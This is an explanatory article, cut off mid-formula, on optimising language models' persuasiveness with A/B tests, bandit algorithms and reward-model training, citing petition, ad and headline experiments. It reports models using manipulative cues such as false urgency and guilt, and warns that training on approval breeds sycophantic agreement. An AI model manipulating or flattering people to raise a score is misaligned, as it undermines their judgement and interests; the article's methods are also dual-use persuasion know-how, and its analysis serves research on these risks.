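# Optimising the Persuasiveness of Language Models with A/B Tests and Reinforcement Learning

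## What it means to optimise persuasion by experiment

A language model is a computer program that writes text, after training on very large amounts of it. Optimising its persuasiveness by experiment means sending its messages to people, recording how they respond, and using those records to make later messages more effective. The process combines two older techniques. A/B testing, long used in advertising, shows different versions of something to randomly chosen groups and compares the results. Reinforcement learning adjusts a program so that its high-scoring outputs become more likely. Persuasion here means any change in what people believe, want or do through communication, honest or not.

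Take an invented case. A charity wants signatures on a petition against sewage in rivers, and an assistant on its website talks to visitors. The charity could improve the assistant's appeal in five steps:

1. The model writes fifty versions of the appeal, called variants. One opens with a child who fell ill after swimming, another with the water company's profits.
2. Software assigns each visitor to a variant at random, and assigns some visitors to no appeal at all.
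3. The charity counts the signatures in each group.
4. It either keeps the winning variants or uses the counts to train the model that wrote them.
5. It starts again, with new variants based on the winners or written by the retrained model.

If the charity only selects a text in step 4, the model doesn't change, and anyone can read the text before it goes out. Training changes the model, so whatever it learns can affect every later conversation, including replies to questions that no test covered.

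Most of these steps are routine on their own. Marketers already use A/B tests to find effective slogans, as Jones and Bergen note in *Lies, Damned Lies, and Distributional Language Statistics* (2024), a review of research on persuasive language models. AI companies train their models on people's ratings. It is less clear how often anyone has combined these steps by sending real people a model's own messages and using the results to train it to persuade.

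### How a model learns from a score

According to *Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI* (2026), a language model first learns to predict the next token, a word or piece of a word, in text from web pages, books and articles. Developers then fine-tune the model, which means training it further on a smaller set of thousands to millions of examples that show the kind of answer they want. Reinforcement learning usually follows.

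*Mathematical methods of reinforcement learning* (2026) contrasts the last two stages. Fine-tuning teaches a model to reproduce answers from a prepared dataset, while reinforcement learning gives feedback on the answer the model has just produced. For the charity, fine-tuning would mean collecting the best appeals from past campaigns and training the assistant to write like them. With reinforcement learning, the assistant would write its own appeals and receive a numerical reward for each, so it could arrive at an appeal that no campaigner has ever written. Jones and Bergen point out that researchers have trained programs to play Go better than the researchers themselves can, and argue that the same might happen with arguments, including ones that exploit weak spots in people's vigilance.

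In symbols, π(y | x) is the probability that the model gives to text y in situation x, and R(x, y) is the reward for that text. Training adjusts the model to raise the average of R over the texts it produces. Asking people to score every text is slow, so developers often train a second model, the reward model, to predict the score, and then update the first model with an algorithm such as proximal policy optimisation (PPO). Training takes account of truth or the reader's interests only if the developers build them into R.

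### Treatment effects

The number of signatures does not show whether an appeal persuaded anyone, because some visitors would have signed anyway. The experiment therefore needs a control group, which sees no appeal. The treatment effect is the average outcome among people who saw the appeal minus the average outcome in the control group. If 30 per cent of the first group sign and 22 per cent of the second, the effect is 8 percentage points (pp). Visitors are assigned to the groups at random, so keen river swimmers end up in both in roughly equal shares and cannot account for the difference. The effect is an average, so an appeal with an effect of 8 pp may have won over ten people in a hundred and put off two who would otherwise have signed.

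The measured effect also depends on what the control group does. Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions*, recruited 14,779 UK adults for two experiments in which AI models tried to get people to sign real petitions. The control group also talked with an AI, but about a neutral topic, so the difference between the groups reflects the persuasive content and not the novelty of chatting with a machine. The persuasive conversations raised the signing rate by 12.8 percentage points in the first experiment and 19.7 in the second. Participants counted as signing only if they went to a separate website, entered a name and email address and pressed the button.

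In *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation*, Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues (2026) at Google DeepMind gave their control group information cards that already leaned towards one side. The results therefore measure how much further a conversation moves people than slanted reading does. The effects would probably look larger against a control group that read nothing.

### Clicks, opinions and actions

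Step 3 requires choosing which response to count. Clicks are the least expensive to measure. An advertiser can calculate an ad's click-through rate, the number of clicks divided by the number of times the ad appeared, within hours and for almost no money. But a click shows curiosity at most. A headline that misstates a story can draw more clicks than an accurate one without changing any reader's mind. Time spent is a similar proxy measure, meaning something easy to record that stands in for the outcome of interest. *Artificial Influence* (Burtell and Woodside, 2023) describes Xiaoice, a companion chatbot that Microsoft first developed in Asia and explicitly designed to maximise the number of conversational turns per session. It reached 23, compared with an average of nine in text conversations between humans, according to an in-house study.

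Surveys come closer to measuring persuasion, since they ask people what they think before and after. Yet people may say they agree and then do nothing about it. Across the 15 combinations of AI model and conversation type in their first experiment, Hackenburg and colleagues found almost no correlation between the effect on support for the petition and the effect on signing it (r = 0.05). Across the eight persuasion strategies in the second experiment, the correlation was 0.18, also indistinguishable from zero. These coefficients are weak evidence that the two effects are unrelated, because they rest on only 15 and eight data points, and the eight strategies differed by only 7.5 pp in their effect on signing, which leaves little variation to explain.

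Filling the conversation with facts about the issue was the most effective strategy for changing stated opinions but the least effective for getting people to sign the petition. It raised signing by 16.2 percentage points, compared with 23.7 for a prompt that let the model mix all the strategies. Optimising for survey answers would therefore have favoured the strategy that produced the fewest signatures. In exploratory analyses, opinions shifted mostly among participants who had not supported the petition beforehand, whereas the effect on signing came mostly from those who had. A system that learns from signatures may thus become good at getting sympathisers to act without becoming any better at changing minds.

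### Persuasion and manipulation

Manipulation is influence that works by deceiving people or bypassing their judgement. Rational persuasion instead gives people reasons they can inspect, and according to Akbulut and colleagues, it succeeds only if the evidence survives the listener's scrutiny. Manipulation avoids that scrutiny by exploiting biases or misrepresenting information. Deception, which induces false beliefs, is one form of manipulation. Jones and Bergen define deception without requiring an intention to deceive, because philosophers disagree about whether language models have intentions or beliefs.

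The line between manipulation and legitimate influence is hard to draw in practice. *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* (2026) gives emotional framing as an example of influence through something other than the merits of an argument. But the sick child in the charity's appeal is emotional and may also be a good reason to sign, if the story is true and such illnesses are common. Jones and Bergen offer the selective use of true facts as evidence that there may be no clear line. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a review of the evidence on general-purpose AI, notes that researchers disagree about how to tell harmful manipulation from legitimate influence.

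A process that counts only responses treats a signature prompted by an accurate pollution figure the same as one prompted by an invented deadline. To detect the difference, somebody has to examine the messages as well as the replies. Akbulut and colleagues examined both in nine studies with 10,101 participants in the UK, the US and India. They separate process harm, which manipulation causes by trying to subvert a person's reasoning, even if the attempt fails, from outcome harm, which occurs only when the person's belief or behaviour changes to their detriment.

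A second language model checked Gemini 3 Pro's replies in the public policy conversations for eight manipulative cues, including appeals to guilt, false promises and false urgency. When Gemini was instructed to use such cues, 30.3 per cent of its replies contained at least one, compared with 8.8 per cent when it was given a hidden goal but told not to deceive. On public policy, both versions moved people more than the cards did, with no significant difference between them, so the extra manipulation produced no detectable gain in persuasion. In the finance studies, though, the version instructed to manipulate did more to strengthen people's existing leanings, and in the health studies it reversed more preferences. Manipulation seems to increase persuasion in some settings and not in others, and an optimiser that measures only outcomes would drift towards manipulation in the settings where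 it works.

### Where the concern comes from

People worried about this process before the experiments were done. Kokotajlo (2020), in the Center on Long-Term Risk's *Persuasion Tools*, listed several kinds of tool that AI might strengthen. One kind, which he called analysers, would improve the focus groups, A/B tests and demographic analysis that campaigns already use, and apply them to many more sorts of content. Another was a chatbot with millions of daily users, which a company first optimises to hold people's attention and then retrains to convince them that, say, a certain government is good. He expected such tools to improve mainly because they depend on big data and AI, which were both advancing rapidly. Among his other reasons was faster feedback. Past propagandists had slow and noisy signals about what worked, while a chatbot could learn constantly from its whole audience, and language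 models had made it easy to measure things as subtle as a user's ideology. Six years later, an article in *Science* forecast millions of small tests of this sort.

Kokotajlo labelled the essay speculation. He expected persuasion tools to improve gradually and defences to improve alongside them. He gave a 5 per cent chance that the problem would prove more important than AI alignment, the effort to make AI systems act as people intend. He still thought small gains mattered, because a small advantage in how fast an idea spreads can add up.

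In *Risks from AI persuasion*, Barnes (2021) drew largely on the thinking of the researcher Carl Shulman. She argued that persuasion suits machine learning unusually well because the task is short, results arrive quickly and data is plentiful. A developer can run A/B tests of ads or brief exchanges, or pay people to chat with the system and report their opinions afterwards. She estimated that $100 million would buy 30 million ten-minute chats at $20 an hour. That is correct at about $3.33 a chat, but the estimate leaves out computing, recruitment and the time people need to answer questions, and the 30 million chats would not all be with different people. Even so, the number is some 1,700 times the 17,950 responses that Hackenburg and colleagues collected.

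Barnes's own doubts were more about the reward signal than the budget. She wrote that what people say straight after a chat is a poor reward, because it is short-term and because professed beliefs are not always real ones. Data on lasting changes that affect how people act is much harder to gather, although follow-up surveys would help. She also argued that our ancestors were under strong evolutionary pressure to become good at manipulating others and at resisting manipulation, so there should be few easy ways for a stranger to change someone's important decisions in a short exchange. Political canvassing in the US seemed to have very small effects, which fitted that view. She gave a 15 per cent probability that highly competent persuasion would be feasible at least a year before AI capable of long-range strategic planning, but described her numbers as "very made-up".

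The petition experiments are relevant to the evolutionary argument but don't settle it. Conversations of about seven minutes had effects far larger than those Barnes associated with canvassing. However, signing a petition takes little effort, the researchers paid people to take part, and the people who responded most already agreed with the cause. The experiments therefore don't show that a stranger's chatbot can talk someone into a decision that goes against their interests.

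### Deliberate and unintended persuasion

Jones and Bergen divide the dangers into misuse, where a person sets out to do harm, and misalignment, where harm arises without the user intending it. In the five steps, misuse means that somebody picks the belief or action they want from people, defines the reward accordingly and lets the process run. A fraudster, a government or an over-zealous charity could do this, and in each case at least one person knows what the target is.

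A company can optimise for persuasion unintentionally through ordinary product development. It asks customers to rate an assistant's answers and trains the assistant on the ratings. Customers tend to like answers that agree with them, so the assistant learns to agree. Barnes warned that "naive customer feedback" would produce systems that tell people what they want to hear and reinforce their misconceptions. She argued that this happens because it is easier to find out whether an explanation convinced a rater, which only requires asking them, than whether it was correct, which requires an expert. A reader who commented on her essay added that even an expert may not help in philosophy, where there is no agreed test of whether an explanation is correct.

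A language model has already persuaded someone without its developer intending it to. Burtell and Woodside recount how Blake Lemoine, a Google engineer checking the company's LaMDA model for discriminatory language, became convinced in 2022 that it was sentient. The episode does not show that training on approval was the cause, and the *International AI Safety Report 2026* says only that current methods of training on human feedback "may" reward manipulation.

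Many commercial systems would fall between the two routes. A firm that trains its assistant to increase sales or minutes of use has chosen the measure, though not any false belief for its customers to hold. It will see the measure improve but may not find out why. Its managers also read the assistant's answers and approve or reject them, so their reactions, like everyone else's, help shape what it learns to write.

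## Testing many messages at once

Some publishers routinely used random assignment and counting, the second and third of the charity's steps, long before language models could write. The fullest public record comes from Upworthy, a US website. *The Upworthy Research Archive* (Matias, Munger and colleagues, 2021) reconstructs its method from company databases and interviews with staff. For each article, writers prepared several "packages", each with a headline and an image. When a visitor's browser requested a page, the software picked one package at random and recorded whether the visitor clicked it. Editors followed the counts, stopped the test when they had seen enough and usually published the leading package across the site. Between January 2013 and April 2015, Upworthy ran 32,487 tests of 150,817 packages, which drew 8.2 million clicks from 538 million assignments.

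This is a parallel test, in which all the variants run at the same time and draw on the same stream of visitors, so a busy news day affects all of them. Upworthy had no control group and compared packages only with one another, which is enough to pick a winner but not to estimate a treatment effect. The labour of writing variants used to limit such tests, and language models remove that limit. Audience size still limits them, because each new variant leaves fewer people for the others.

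### How many people a test needs

Two groups will differ a little even if they read the same message, simply because they contain different people. A common rule of thumb gives the number of people each group needs if a real difference is to stand out from this noise:

n = 16 × variance / difference²

The variance measures how widely individual outcomes scatter around their average. With n people per group, the test has an 80 per cent chance of detecting a true difference of the chosen size, and a 5 per cent chance of reporting a difference when none exists. The 16 is 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)², rounded up. A difference is significant at the 5 per cent level if it is at least 1.96 standard errors from zero. Adding 0.84 raises the chance of reaching that threshold to 80 per cent, and the 2 accounts for the noise in both groups' averages.

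Meta's test of AdLlama, a model that writes ads, produced click rates of 3.1 and 3.3 per cent. A yes-or-no outcome with probability p has a variance of p(1 − p), which is about 0.031 here, and the difference is 0.002. By the rule, detecting it takes 16 × 0.031 / 0.000004, or about 124,000 views per variant. Suppose opinions on a scale of 0 to 100 have a standard deviation of 27 points, which gives a variance of 729. Detecting a difference of 1 pp then takes 16 × 729, or about 11,700 people per variant. That is about a tenth as many, but each person has to answer a survey, while an ad view costs very little.

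Because the rule divides by the square of the difference, detecting a difference half as large takes four times as many people. Detecting a difference of 0.1 pp in opinion would take almost 1.2 million people per variant. Ordinary survey experiments are far smaller, but a platform with hundreds of millions of users could in principle run one that large if it could get enough of them to answer.

Upworthy's totals are large, but its individual tests were small. *LOLA* (2024), which proposes an algorithm for testing content with help from a language model, reports that the average package received 3,569 views and 54 clicks, a rate of 1.5 per cent. A test of that size can reliably detect only differences of about 0.8 pp or more, such as 1.5 versus 2.3 per cent. Matias and colleagues report that Upworthy never calculated in advance how many views it needed, and that editors decided when to stop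 while watching the results. Stopping tests this way produces false winners, because a package gets many chances to be ahead by luck. But for a publisher that must choose some headline anyway, picking the slightly worse of two near-equals does little harm.

Pooling many small tests makes it possible to measure the effect of a feature that the messages share. *Statistical Foundations of LLM-based A/B Testing* (2026) identifies 417 two-variant Upworthy tests in which only one headline was a question. If those tests had the typical 3,200 or so views per variant, question and non-question headlines would each have about 1.3 million views. That is enough to detect an average difference of about 0.04 percentage points, provided that questions work in much the same way for every article. Pooling can also correct intuitions. Jung and An (2026) found in *Grounding Language Models in Revealed Audience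 Behavior* that question headlines lowered clicks on Upworthy, although a language model tended to favour them when asked which headline it would click.

The rule covers a single comparison. If the charity compared 1,000 variants with a control group at the 5 per cent level, it would find about 50 "effects" even if no message did anything. To keep the chance of any false report at 5 per cent across all 1,000 comparisons, it would need a stricter threshold, which would raise the 16 in the rule to about 48, tripling the size of every group. But the charity only has to pick a good variant, which is less demanding than proving that each one works.

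### What picking the winner gains

Suppose the true effects of K messages have a standard deviation of τ. The test measures each effect with an error whose standard deviation, s, is 27/√n when n people see each message. These errors add to the real differences between messages, so the measured effects vary more than the true ones, with a standard deviation of √(τ² + s²). If effects and errors are both normally distributed, the highest measured effect is on average E_K × √(τ² + s²) above the mean, where E_K is the expected maximum of K draws from a standard normal distribution. E_K is 1.54 for 10 draws, 2.51 for 100, 3.24 for 1,000 and 3.85 for 10,000.

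Part of that lead is luck. True differences account for a share τ² / (τ² + s²) of the variance in the measurements, and on average the same share of the winner's lead is real. Multiplying the two expressions gives

expected true gain = E_K × τ² / √(τ² + s²)

With τ = 1 pp, the winner's lead over the average message works out as follows.

| People in the test | Variants | People per variant | Measured lead (pp) | True lead (pp) |
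|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 million | 10 | 100,000 | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| 1 million | 100 | 10,000 | 2.6 | 2.4 |
| 1 million | 1,000 | 1,000 | 4.3 | 2.5 |
| 1 million | 10,000 | 100 | 11.1 | 1.3 |
| 20 million | 1,000 | 20,000 | 3.3 | 3.2 |

With a million people, the best number of variants to test is a few hundred, which gives a gain of about 2.6 pp. Going from 100 variants to 1,000 adds only 0.1 pp, and with 10,000 the winner is worse than the best of ten, because the top score is then mostly due to luck. With 20 million people, testing 1,000 variants gives a gain of 3.2 pp. Even an infinite audience would hardly improve on that, since the best of 1,000 messages is on average only 3.24 pp better than the mean.

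The table assumes a normal distribution. If a few messages were far better than all the rest, testing many messages would help more than the table shows. A single test also finds only the best of the messages it starts with. The charity's fifth step, writing new variants based on the winners, can raise the average quality of the messages in the next round, so ten rounds with 100,000 people each may achieve more than one round with a million. This works only if the new variants keep the winners' advantage.

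### The winner's curse

In the table, the winner's measured lead is never smaller than its true lead, and in tests with many messages it is much larger. Statisticians call this the winner's curse. A message comes first partly because it is good and partly because the people who happened to see it responded well. The second advantage disappears when everyone else sees the message.

Berman, Zhang and Zhao (2026), in *Valuing Winners*, distinguish two versions of the winner's curse and relate both to the loss from choosing the wrong message. In the test with a million people and 1,000 variants, the winner has a measured lead of 4.26 pp and a true lead of 2.47 pp, so the measurement overstates that message's lead by about 1.8 pp (the selective winner's curse). The best message has an expected lead of 3.24 pp, so the same measurement overstates the best message's lead by about 1.0 pp (the global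 winner's curse). The difference between these two errors, about 0.8 pp, is regret, which is what the charity loses by sending the apparent winner instead of the best message.

A charity that only wants to send the best message can ignore the exaggeration in the winner's score. In Berman and colleagues' simulations, choosing the message with the highest score was the best way to keep regret low. The inflated score does harm when somebody relies on it, for example to decide whether a campaign was worth its cost. No single correction method was best in every case. The uncorrected estimate did well when the messages differed greatly, but when they were nearly alike, it was better to choose the winner with one part of the data and measure its effect with another.

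The error can build up when results are added together. *Breaking the Winner's Curse with Bayesian Hybrid Shrinkage* (2026) describes how technology companies add up the measured effects of a year's product changes to decide where to invest. If they count only the changes that passed a threshold, the total tends to be too high, because luck helped some of those changes pass. The bias is typically largest when the data are noisy and the true effects are small, as is usual in persuasion. Testing the winner again against a control group would remove the bias, but repeating every test is expensive.

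### Sending more people to the better messages

When a test splits its audience evenly among many messages, most people see one that turns out to be inferior. Bandit algorithms, named after one-armed bandit slot machines, reduce this waste by showing the better messages to more people while the test is still running. They have to balance using the message that looks best so far against trying the others, in case the early results were misleading.

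Thompson sampling is one of the simplest such algorithms. Suppose that headlines A and B have had 1,000 views each, with 10 clicks for A and 16 for B. For each headline, the algorithm keeps a probability distribution over its possible click rates. The distributions are centred near 1.1 per cent for A and 1.7 per cent for B, and are still wide because there are so few clicks. When the next visitor arrives, the algorithm draws one value at random from each distribution and shows the headline with the higher value. B has the higher value about 88 per cent of the time, so it is shown to about that share of visitors. If, after 10,000 views in total, A has 20 clicks from 2,000 views and B has 128 from 8,000, B is shown to more than 95 per cent of new visitors. The two headlines have received 148 clicks between them, compared with about 130 from an even split at the same click rates.

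*LOLA* and other methods start from a language model's predictions so that fewer visitors see the weak variants. But bandits also do well without these predictions when the outcome is a click. *A Batched Multi-Armed Bandit Approach to News Headline Testing* (2019) evaluates a version of Thompson sampling that updates after each batch of visitors. The algorithm began by splitting traffic equally among the headlines, and for 99.25 per cent of the articles it ended up sending most readers to the headline with the highest click rate. It also earned more clicks than the usual practice of testing first and then publishing the winner.

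A bandit is less useful when results are delayed. Clicks arrive within seconds, but if the outcome is an opinion measured a week later, the algorithm has to assign everyone who arrives in the first week without any results. A campaign that reaches its whole audience in three days would then gain nothing from a bandit. Rare outcomes cause a similar problem. If one click in a hundred led to a donation, the two ads in the AdLlama example would bring donations from 0.031 and 0.033 per cent of views. By the rule of thumb, the test would then need 12.8 million views per variant instead of 124,000, and a bandit that counted donations would stay close to an even split for most of that time. Both problems give an organisation a reason to let the algorithm count clicks, even if clicks are a poor guide to what it wants.

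Bandits also measure losing variants less well than fixed tests do, because few people see those variants. Another problem is that the audience may change while the bandit is adjusting each variant's share of visitors. Upworthy's staff told Matias and colleagues that a popular article about a celebrity could fill a day's tests with that person's admirers. A fixed parallel test would spread the admirers evenly across the variants. But if a bandit sent 50 per cent of visitors to a headline on Monday and 90 per cent on Tuesday, Tuesday's visitors would be overrepresented in that headline's results. A simple comparison of click rates could not then separate the effect of the headline from differences between the two days' visitors.

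### How much real messages differ

The gain from testing depends heavily on τ, the true spread between messages, and τ = 1 pp was only an assumption. The best evidence comes from US election campaigns. *How experiments help campaigns persuade voters* (Hewitt, Broockman and colleagues, 2024) analyses the complete archive of 146 experiments that campaigns ran on candidate ads in 2018 and 2020 through the ad-testing company Swayable. The archive covers 617 video ads from 51 campaigns, all Democratic or left-leaning, and more than 500,000 respondents. Respondents saw either an ad or an unrelated public service announcement, then rated how likely they were to vote for the candidate. Because the archive is complete, campaigns could not leave out the ads that failed.

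In races below the presidential level, the average ad raised the vote-choice measure by 2.3 pp in 2018 and 1.2 pp in 2020. In the 2020 presidential race, it raised it by 0.8 pp. After removing sampling noise, the researchers estimated the true spread between ads at 1.4, 0.5 and 0.3 pp respectively. (The article's text gives the first spread as 1.5 pp, but the *Errata for How Experiments Help Campaigns Persuade Voters* corrects it to 1.4.) The spread is about half the average effect, so ads that work 50 per cent better or worse than average are common.

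Given a million people and 100 variants, the formula predicts a winner 3.4 pp better than average if the spread is 1.4 pp, but only 0.6 pp better if the spread is 0.3 pp. With the smaller spread, increasing the number of variants to 1,000 would reduce the gain to 0.3 pp. The campaigns' own tests had roughly 800 people per ad, which would leave an error of nearly 1 pp at the 27-point standard deviation assumed above. In 2020 Swayable's surveys also recorded party and ideology, which makes the estimates more precise, but picking the best presidential ad from one such test must still have depended a good deal on luck. In *Six Insights for Building Winning Campaigns in 2026*, Swayable says that it tested ads for most battleground congressional campaigns in 2025, and it cites the top tenth of ads as proof that a good message can persuade on any topic. Unless Swayable corrected for selection, some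 of those ads are in the top tenth by chance.

Campaigns could skip testing if they knew what makes an ad persuasive. Hewitt and colleagues had research assistants code the ads for tone, messenger, emotional appeal, use of facts and other features that academics or consultants consider important. Hardly any feature predicted success consistently. The exception was that "pushier" ads had larger effects on a candidate's favourability in both sets of 2020 races, though not on vote choice. What worked in 2018 often did not work in 2020. Results seem more stable within an election. When the researchers reanalysed other studies that had tested policy ads twice, six months apart, the ads that did better the first time tended to do better again.

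Hand-coded features may be too crude. Jung and An gave an 8-billion-parameter language model pairs of Upworthy headlines for the same article and asked which one it would click. It chose the actual winner 53.7 per cent of the time, barely better than chance, but 86.5 per cent of the time after training on click data from earlier tests. The text therefore does help predict clicks, although learning how took thousands of earlier tests, and all the pairs had clearly different click rates. Political ads provide far fewer tests to learn from, and their outcomes are less immediate.

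In 67 per cent of the tests in Jung and An's evaluation period, at least one pair of headlines had significantly different click rates. With four or five headlines in a test, chance alone would produce such a pair in perhaps a fifth or a quarter of cases, so the headline made a real difference in many of the tests, but not all. The differences can be large, as in a pair about Batman's mental health that Jung and An chose as an illustration, though it is not typical. A headline quoting a woman's view of the superhero drew clicks from 1.20 per cent of viewers, and one asking why nobody called Batman crazy drew 0.27 per cent.

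The archive also shows that a large automated system can go wrong without anyone noticing. *Correction to the Upworthy Research Archive* (Matias et al., 2024) reports that the website probably failed to assign headlines at random between June 2013 and January 2014, likely because a cache, a store of ready-made pages, kept serving the same version. The fault may have affected 7,004 tests, or 22 per cent of the total. Matias and colleagues discovered it years later from unequal numbers of views. According to the Upworthy Research Archive's *About the Archive*, the fault did not materially change the findings of six earlier studies that used the data. Jung and An left out the affected period.

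For political campaigns, even small differences between ads can justify a test. Hewitt and colleagues simulated a typical US Senate race and found that a campaign should spend 10 to 13 per cent of its media budget on testing ads. The richest campaigns gained most, because they could afford larger tests and then show the winning ad to more people. The simulation assumes that differences measured in a survey shrink in proportion when the ads run on television, and the researchers know of no test of that assumption. For the 2020 races below presidential level, they estimated that the effect in surveys was about 100 times the effect in the field (1.51 percentage points compared with 0.015).

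### Tailoring messages to groups

A message that persuades pensioners may not persuade students, so the message that performs best overall may not be the best one for every group. Tailoring means choosing or writing a different message for each group. But each group then needs its own test results, so the same audience must be divided among more tests.

Take again a million people, 100 variants and a spread of 1 pp in the messages' overall effects. Suppose also that each group's response to a message varies around the overall response with a standard deviation of 0.5 pp. Using one message for everyone gives a gain of 2.4 pp. With two equal groups, each variant is tested on 5,000 people per group, and choosing a separate winner for each group raises the gain to about 2.7 pp. Four yes-or-no characteristics, such as sex, age over 50, party and religion, create 16 groups, with 625 people per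 variant in each. The error of each estimate then rises to 1.1 pp and the gain falls to 2.0 pp, which is less than with one message for everyone. Statistical models can reduce this loss by combining a group's results with everyone else's, but they cannot replace the missing data on small groups.

*Study: Microtargeting works, just not the way people think* (MIT News) describes an experiment on video ads by Tappin, Wittenberg and colleagues (2023) that fits this pattern. The researchers first showed more than 23,000 people ads for a US immigration bill or for universal basic income. A machine-learning model then learned from the results which ad worked best on which kind of person. In a second phase, more than 5,000 people saw basic information only, a random ad, the best overall ad, or an ad the model picked for them using one to four personal characteristics. Targeting by one characteristic,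 such as party, was 70 per cent more effective than showing everyone the best overall ad. Using more characteristics brought no further benefit.

The 70 per cent is probably imprecise. Splitting 5,000 people evenly into four groups leaves about 1,250 in each, enough by the rule of thumb to detect differences of about 3 pp. The advantage also varied greatly between the two issues and was smaller in another experiment that simulated a less common kind of campaign. Rand, one of the researchers, said that a company selling goods on Facebook learns who bought them and can keep improving its targeting, whereas a political campaign rarely learns how anyone voted.

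Language models can also tailor messages by writing a new one for each person instead of choosing from tested ones. Argyle, Busby and colleagues (2025), in *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI*, had GPT-4 argue against the views of about 3,700 Americans, half on immigration and half on what schools should teach. Some read a generic message, some read a message written for their traits and beliefs, and others had one of two kinds of short conversation with the model. Most of these treatments shifted attitudes by 2.5 to 4 pp compared with the control groups, but the tailored message did no better than the generic one.

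That null result is informative even with only about 300 people per condition. Participants answered the same three questions before and after, so lasting differences between people largely cancelled out, and the researchers calculate that they could detect gaps of more than about 1.5 pp. A 70 per cent improvement on an effect of 2.5 to 4 pp would be 1.8 to 2.8 pp, which they would probably have detected, but they could easily have missed a 20 per cent improvement. When they analysed the texts, they also found that the core arguments were much the same in every condition, so GPT-4 mainly changed the presentation. Tappin and colleagues instead used a model that could choose between different ads based on how similar people had responded. The two results are compatible if measured responses are a better basis for tailoring than a language model's guess about what will appeal to somebody.

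Other results on written messages are mixed. *Evaluating the persuasive influence of political microtargeting with large language models* (Hackenburg and Margetts, 2024) found that GPT-4 messages tailored to the reader were no more persuasive than its best untargeted message, and a large 2025 study in *Science* found that personalisation mattered less than how developers trained and prompted a model. By contrast, *The persuasive effects of political microtargeting* (Simchon, Edwards and Lewandowsky, 2024) reports small but consistent gains from matching ads to personality in four studies. It estimates that this would persuade 2,490 more people in every 100,000. However, it counts people as persuaded if they rate the ad above the midpoint of a persuasiveness scale, and people can find an ad persuasive without changing their minds.

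El Fraihi, Amieur and colleagues (2026), in *How Persuasive Are LLMs in the Wild?*, tested tailored ads on Meta's platforms in the UK rather than in surveys. Language models wrote ads for a travel article, aimed at women, men, young adults or older adults. Some ads matched the group's way of speaking, some introduced themes associated with the group, and some stressed the parts of the article most likely to interest it. The ads ran for three days alongside a general ad and an image without text, and the researchers counted likes, shares, comments and saves. Tailoring did not significantly increase engagement overall. Among older adults, matching the tone significantly reduced it. The tone-matched ad drew a response from 14 per cent of those reached, compared with 19 per cent for the general ad and 13 per cent for the image alone.

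Each ad reached only about 480 to 820 people, and roughly a fifth of them responded. By the rule of thumb, a test of that size can reliably detect only differences of about 7 pp or more, so a gain of 2 or 3 pp from tailoring would have been too small to detect reliably. Detecting a difference of 2 pp would have taken almost 7,000 people per ad.

It was also not a true randomised experiment. Meta's testing tool divides the audience into separate groups, but within each group the delivery system still selects the people it predicts will engage with that particular ad. In a separate trial, El Fraihi and colleagues did not tell Meta whom to reach. Men made up 62.7 per cent of those who saw the image without text, but 54.4 per cent when the ad included text in a tone meant for women. Text in a tone meant for older adults instead reduced their share of the audience from 14.1 to 8.1 per cent. An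 advertiser who compares two texts in this way is also comparing the two audiences that Meta selected for them.

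## Training a model on test results with policy gradients

If the charity only tests appeals, it has to write and test fifty new ones when it moves from river sewage to safer cycling. Training a model on the test results can save some of that work. If appeals that open with a named person tend to win, the trained model will open more of its appeals that way, including appeals for causes the charity hasn't tested yet.

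What a model learns from test results carries over to new subjects, at least in online shopping. Chen, Ren and colleagues (2025), in *CTR-Driven Ad Text Generation via Online Feedback Preference Optimization*, trained a 7-billion-parameter language model at Alibaba on tests of product titles, then had it write titles for a million other products. These drew 4.8 per cent more clicks per view than the titles people had written. A version that imitated successful titles, without training on the test results, drew 0.6 per cent fewer. Product titles are short and similar, so what a model learns from some probably applies to others more easily than it would with political arguments.

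### From test results to a reward model

The first step is to turn each test's results into pairs. If the appeal about the sick child drew more signatures than the one about company profits, the sick-child appeal is recorded as the winner, y_w, and the company-profits appeal as the loser, y_l, along with the situation x (here, the petition). Both texts should come from the same randomised test. *Aligning Language Models with Observational Data* (2025) warns that a news site that trains a model on old click records may mistake the effect of a time trend for the effect of a headline's wording.

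The charity then fits a reward model, which gives each text a score r(x, y). The Bradley–Terry formula, named after two statisticians who published it in 1952, links the scores to the chance of winning:

P(y₁ beats y₂) = exp(r(x, y₁)) / [exp(r(x, y₁)) + exp(r(x, y₂))] = σ(r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₂))

Here σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^−z), which turns any number into a probability. Two texts with equal scores each win half the time, while a text that scores 1 higher than its rival wins 73 per cent of the time, and one that scores 2 higher wins 88 per cent. Training adjusts the reward model to minimise the average of the loss −log σ(r(x, y_w) − r(x, y_l)). The loss is 0.31 if the winner's score is 1 higher than the loser's and 1.31 if it is 1 lower, and it keeps growing as the loser's score rises further above the winner's.

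Only the differences between scores for a given x affect the predicted probabilities, since adding the same number to every score leaves those probabilities unchanged (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, *Direct Preference Optimization*, 2023). We can therefore use the scores to rank appeals for one petition, but we can't use them to tell whether any appeal works better than no appeal unless the pairs also include the control group.

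A pair also discards the size of the win. Suppose two ads have true click rates of 3.1 and 3.3 per cent. The better ad would win about 53 per cent of tests with 100 views per ad, 64 per cent with 2,000 and 99.8 per cent with 124,000. A Bradley–Terry model fitted to many such results would score the better ad higher by 0.1, 0.6 or 6, depending on the size of the tests, even though readers' tastes are the same in all of them. Noise in the pairs also limits a reward model's measured accuracy. *Improving Generative Ad Text on Facebook using Reinforcement Learning* (Jiang, Nikulkov and colleagues, 2025) reports that AdLlama's reward model picked the winner in about 57 per cent of unseen pairs.

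One remedy is to train on the numbers of views and clicks instead of on wins. Jung and An tried both on Upworthy headlines. The model trained on counts ranked 87.4 per cent of clearly separated pairs correctly, compared with 85.5 per cent for the model trained on wins. The gap was wider on a measure that also depends on how large the differences are (0.130 against 0.092). Small reward models can also be accurate. One with 0.6 billion parameters reached 83.2 per cent, while Anthropic's much larger Claude Opus 5.5, prompted once without any training on clicks, reached 72.1 per cent.

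Some outcomes are much harder to predict from text than clicks on headlines. When Jung and An trained an 8-billion-parameter model to predict how long people would watch short videos, it was right about 56 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent for guessing. A company that wanted to maximise viewing time would get little guidance from such a reward model.

### The policy gradient

Training now alternates between writing and updating. The model writes several appeals, the reward model scores them, and the algorithm changes the probability of writing each one. Schulman, Wolski and colleagues (2017), in *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms*, give the usual formula for the direction of the change. For whole texts it reads:

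g = average of [A × ∇_θ log π_θ(y | x)]

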